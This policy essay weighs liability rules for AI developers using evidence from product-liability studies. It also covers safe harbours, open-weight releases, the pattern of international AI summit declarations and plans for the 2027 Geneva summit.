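The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared liability costs with research spending across American manufacturers in 1993. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more product innovation, probably because companies facing moderate claims invest in safer designs. At the average level in the sample, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. At very high levels, the effect was negative, probably because companies facing enormous claims leave the business.

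In 2017 Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American states that had limited doctors' liability. Inventors in those states patented significantly fewer medical devices afterwards, presumably because doctors with less to fear from lawsuits were less willing to pay for safer equipment.

Their later study, published in 2022, found the opposite effect in a supply chain. The chemical company DuPont had sold the Teflon used in a line of jaw implants, a few cents' worth for each one. When the implants failed and their maker went bankrupt, hundreds of patients sued DuPont. It won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them, and suppliers began refusing to sell materials for permanent implants. Patenting of new implants then fell sharply compared with other medical technology, but patenting of the materials themselves did not.

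A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model for a few cents a request is in much the same position as DuPont. If it were liable for everything that thousands of other companies built on the model, it might refuse to serve hospitals or banks. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike Teflon, can pursue goals and write code, and its developer can do far more than a plastics supplier to make the final product safe. Still, the implant study is a good reason to hold each company liable for what it controls, so that the developer pays for faults in the model and the company that built the application pays for faults in the application.

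Opponents of liability often cite light aircraft. American production fell from about 17,800 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed lawsuits over old planes. Congress then barred most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed making small piston planes, but the industry has never returned to a quarter of its 1978 output, so lawsuits can explain only part of the decline.

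Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that the law also reduced accidents, which few people had expected. A plane's chance of an accident fell by about 14% once its manufacturer was no longer liable for it. Owners who could not sue flew less at night, filed more flight plans and retired old aircraft. This is an argument against liability where users control the risk. It does not apply to people who have no such control, such as someone on the ground or the owner of a factory that another person's AI agent has wrecked.

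None of these studies is about AI, and all concern products whose dangers were fairly well understood. Still, they undermine the claims that any liability harms innovation and that more liability is always better. The EU's new liability rules will provide a more direct test from December 2026, although their effect will be hard to separate from that of the AI Act.

### Certainty, safe harbours and open weights

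Most governments want something between full liability and none. The clause on large-scale damages in the 2026 Paris Declaration mentions legal certainty, which is valuable because it helps companies plan. A company can budget for an expected $10 million a year, but it will have trouble buying insurance if it might owe nothing or $500 million depending on how a judge classifies software. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from their policies. However, companies that ask for legal certainty often want low liability, which is a different thing.

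One way to encourage safety is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some claims if it meets stated conditions. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. A business sued over a breach can defend itself by showing that it reasonably followed a recognised security framework, including the voluntary ones that NIST publishes. A legislature could offer a similar defence to companies that follow a framework that came out of a summit. The 2026 Paris Declaration states that "clear incentives can be used" to encourage safety, which would cover safe harbours, although it does not name them.

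American politicians have proposed several ways to protect AI developers from liability. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let licensed private bodies certify models and given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The bill stalled in 2025. In June of that year, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a federal bill that would protect developers from lawsuits over tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals if the developers published certain documents about the model. This is a very weak condition for immunity, because publishing a document does not make a model safe.

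The outside audit therefore matters more than the paperwork. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that patients could not bring most state-law claims over medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved through its strictest procedure. The agency spent about 1,200 hours reviewing each application. Nobody examines a frontier model under comparable rules, and METR doubted that Anthropic's own methods would detect a rise in risk. Immunity based on today's evaluations would block many legal claims in return for only weak assurance that the models are safe.

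Another flaw of full immunity, which better audits would not remove, is that it takes away a company's financial incentive to do more than the auditor requires. Suppose Northgate has taken every required measure and would still expect to pay $30 million in damages if it were liable. One more precaution, costing $5 million, would halve that. Northgate would save $15 million in damages by taking the precaution if it were liable, but nothing if passing the audit had made it immune.

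A narrower safe harbour keeps most of the incentive. It could protect an audited company only from punitive damages, or it could require the claimant to prove that an audited company was careless, while an unaudited company would have to prove that it was not. A government could also protect the company and pay victims from a separate fund. Congress did this for childhood vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, funds compensation without proof of fault, and the programme has paid more than $5 billion. It works partly because doctors know the common side effects of vaccines and can recognise them, but there is no comparable list of harms for AI.

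Risk and development are hardest to weigh for open-weight models. Their developers give away most of the benefit and may earn nothing from the users who cause harm, so the argument about unpaid benefits applies most strongly to them. Countries that cannot afford frontier systems also depend on these models. But developers cannot recall downloaded weights, and users can remove the safeguards.

A blanket exemption from liability would reward companies for choosing the form of release they can control least. Making developers liable for everything users later do would probably end open release by any company with assets. It would be more reasonable to judge a developer's decision to release by what it tested, including with the safeguards removed, and what it should have foreseen at the time. Companies that host or adapt the model would be liable for what they add. Hobbyists and universities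 could keep an exemption for models too weak to do severe damage.

### Do more signatures mean weaker promises?

In 1980, the political scientist Arild Underdal described a "law of the least ambitious program", which holds that when everyone must agree, the least enthusiastic party determines how ambitious the agreement is. New Delhi and the second Paris text seem to fit this law. The table lists seven texts in order of their original size.

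| Text | First signatories | Definite acts they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 states and the EU | None; an intention to link safety institutes |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies | Publish a framework, set thresholds, hold back dangerous models |
| 2026 Paris Declaration | 9 states, 9 companies | Publish evaluations, disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms, offer whistleblower channels |
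| Call for Control, 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission | None; leaders ask others to act |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 states and the EU | None |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 states, 15 institutions | An observatory on energy use |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 88 states and organisations | None |

None of the three largest groups of signatories promised anything definite about dangerous models, but neither did two of the four smaller groups, so a small group does not guarantee a definite promise. Companies signed both of the strongest texts. A company controls its models and can promise to test one or switch it off, whereas most governments have no frontier model. Who signs may therefore matter more than how many sign, though the evidence is only seven texts, on different subjects and under different hosts.

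Agreements can also avoid the effect of Underdal's law. Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that a larger group weakens an agreement only if every member has to accept the same standard. If members can set their own, an unenthusiastic newcomer need not lower anyone else's. Under the Seoul commitments, each company chose its own thresholds, and four more companies joined without weakening the text. The drawback is that a newcomer may choose a meaningless standard.

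A small group of governments can also write a demanding agreement and let others join later. About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer on its first day in 1987. Nearly every country has joined since, and the members have made the limits much stricter. They also restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Macron's idea of tying market access to the principles of the 2026 Paris Declaration would add similar pressure. Without such a condition, a government gives up little by signing.

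Both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi text, an outcome the second Paris meeting could not achieve. A text that keeps rivals talking can be worth having even if it contains no substantive commitments, provided that someone adds them later. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing suggests that the two governments will accept a specific duty when they negotiate it themselves and both expect to benefit.

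### The plans for Geneva

Switzerland wants its June 2027 summit to satisfy both those who prioritise development and those who prioritise reducing risk. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are (1) AI as a source of innovation, well-being and social progress and (2) the reliable and responsible development and use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will carry out the plans. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the summit is expected to cost nearly six million francs and that sponsors must have no influence.

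The Swiss minister Albert Rösti has promised attention to human rights and the inclusion of developing countries, and said that AI governance must work in practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026) reported that Parmelin called India a key partner for the summit and supported fair access to the benefits of AI. Access will therefore stay on the agenda. Neither man mentioned compensation for harm in these announcements.

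In *Parldigi direkt*, Gerhard Andrey (2026), a Green member of the Swiss parliament, asks for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear power, major banks and dangerous chemicals. He also asks for standards and independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models. He would turn Switzerland's national cybersecurity test institute into a testing centre whose findings are recognised internationally, and would change the motto to "Innovation through Trust".

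His comparison with banking is the most useful for liability. For about fifty years, a committee in Basel has written non-binding banking standards that national regulators have turned into binding rules. The best known require a bank to hold enough capital to absorb its own losses. A Geneva equivalent could recommend how much insurance or capital a frontier developer should hold against the harm its models might do, and leave each country to require it. But Basel had the advantage that its members were already supervising banks when they first met, whereas most governments have no authority that supervises AI developers.

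Andrey and colleagues from every party group in parliament have submitted a motion calling for this kind of ambition and the money to support it. The Swiss government hesitated at first but has now recommended that parliament accept it. The six million francs cover only the organisation of the summit, and an independent testing centre would need staff and computers every year afterwards.
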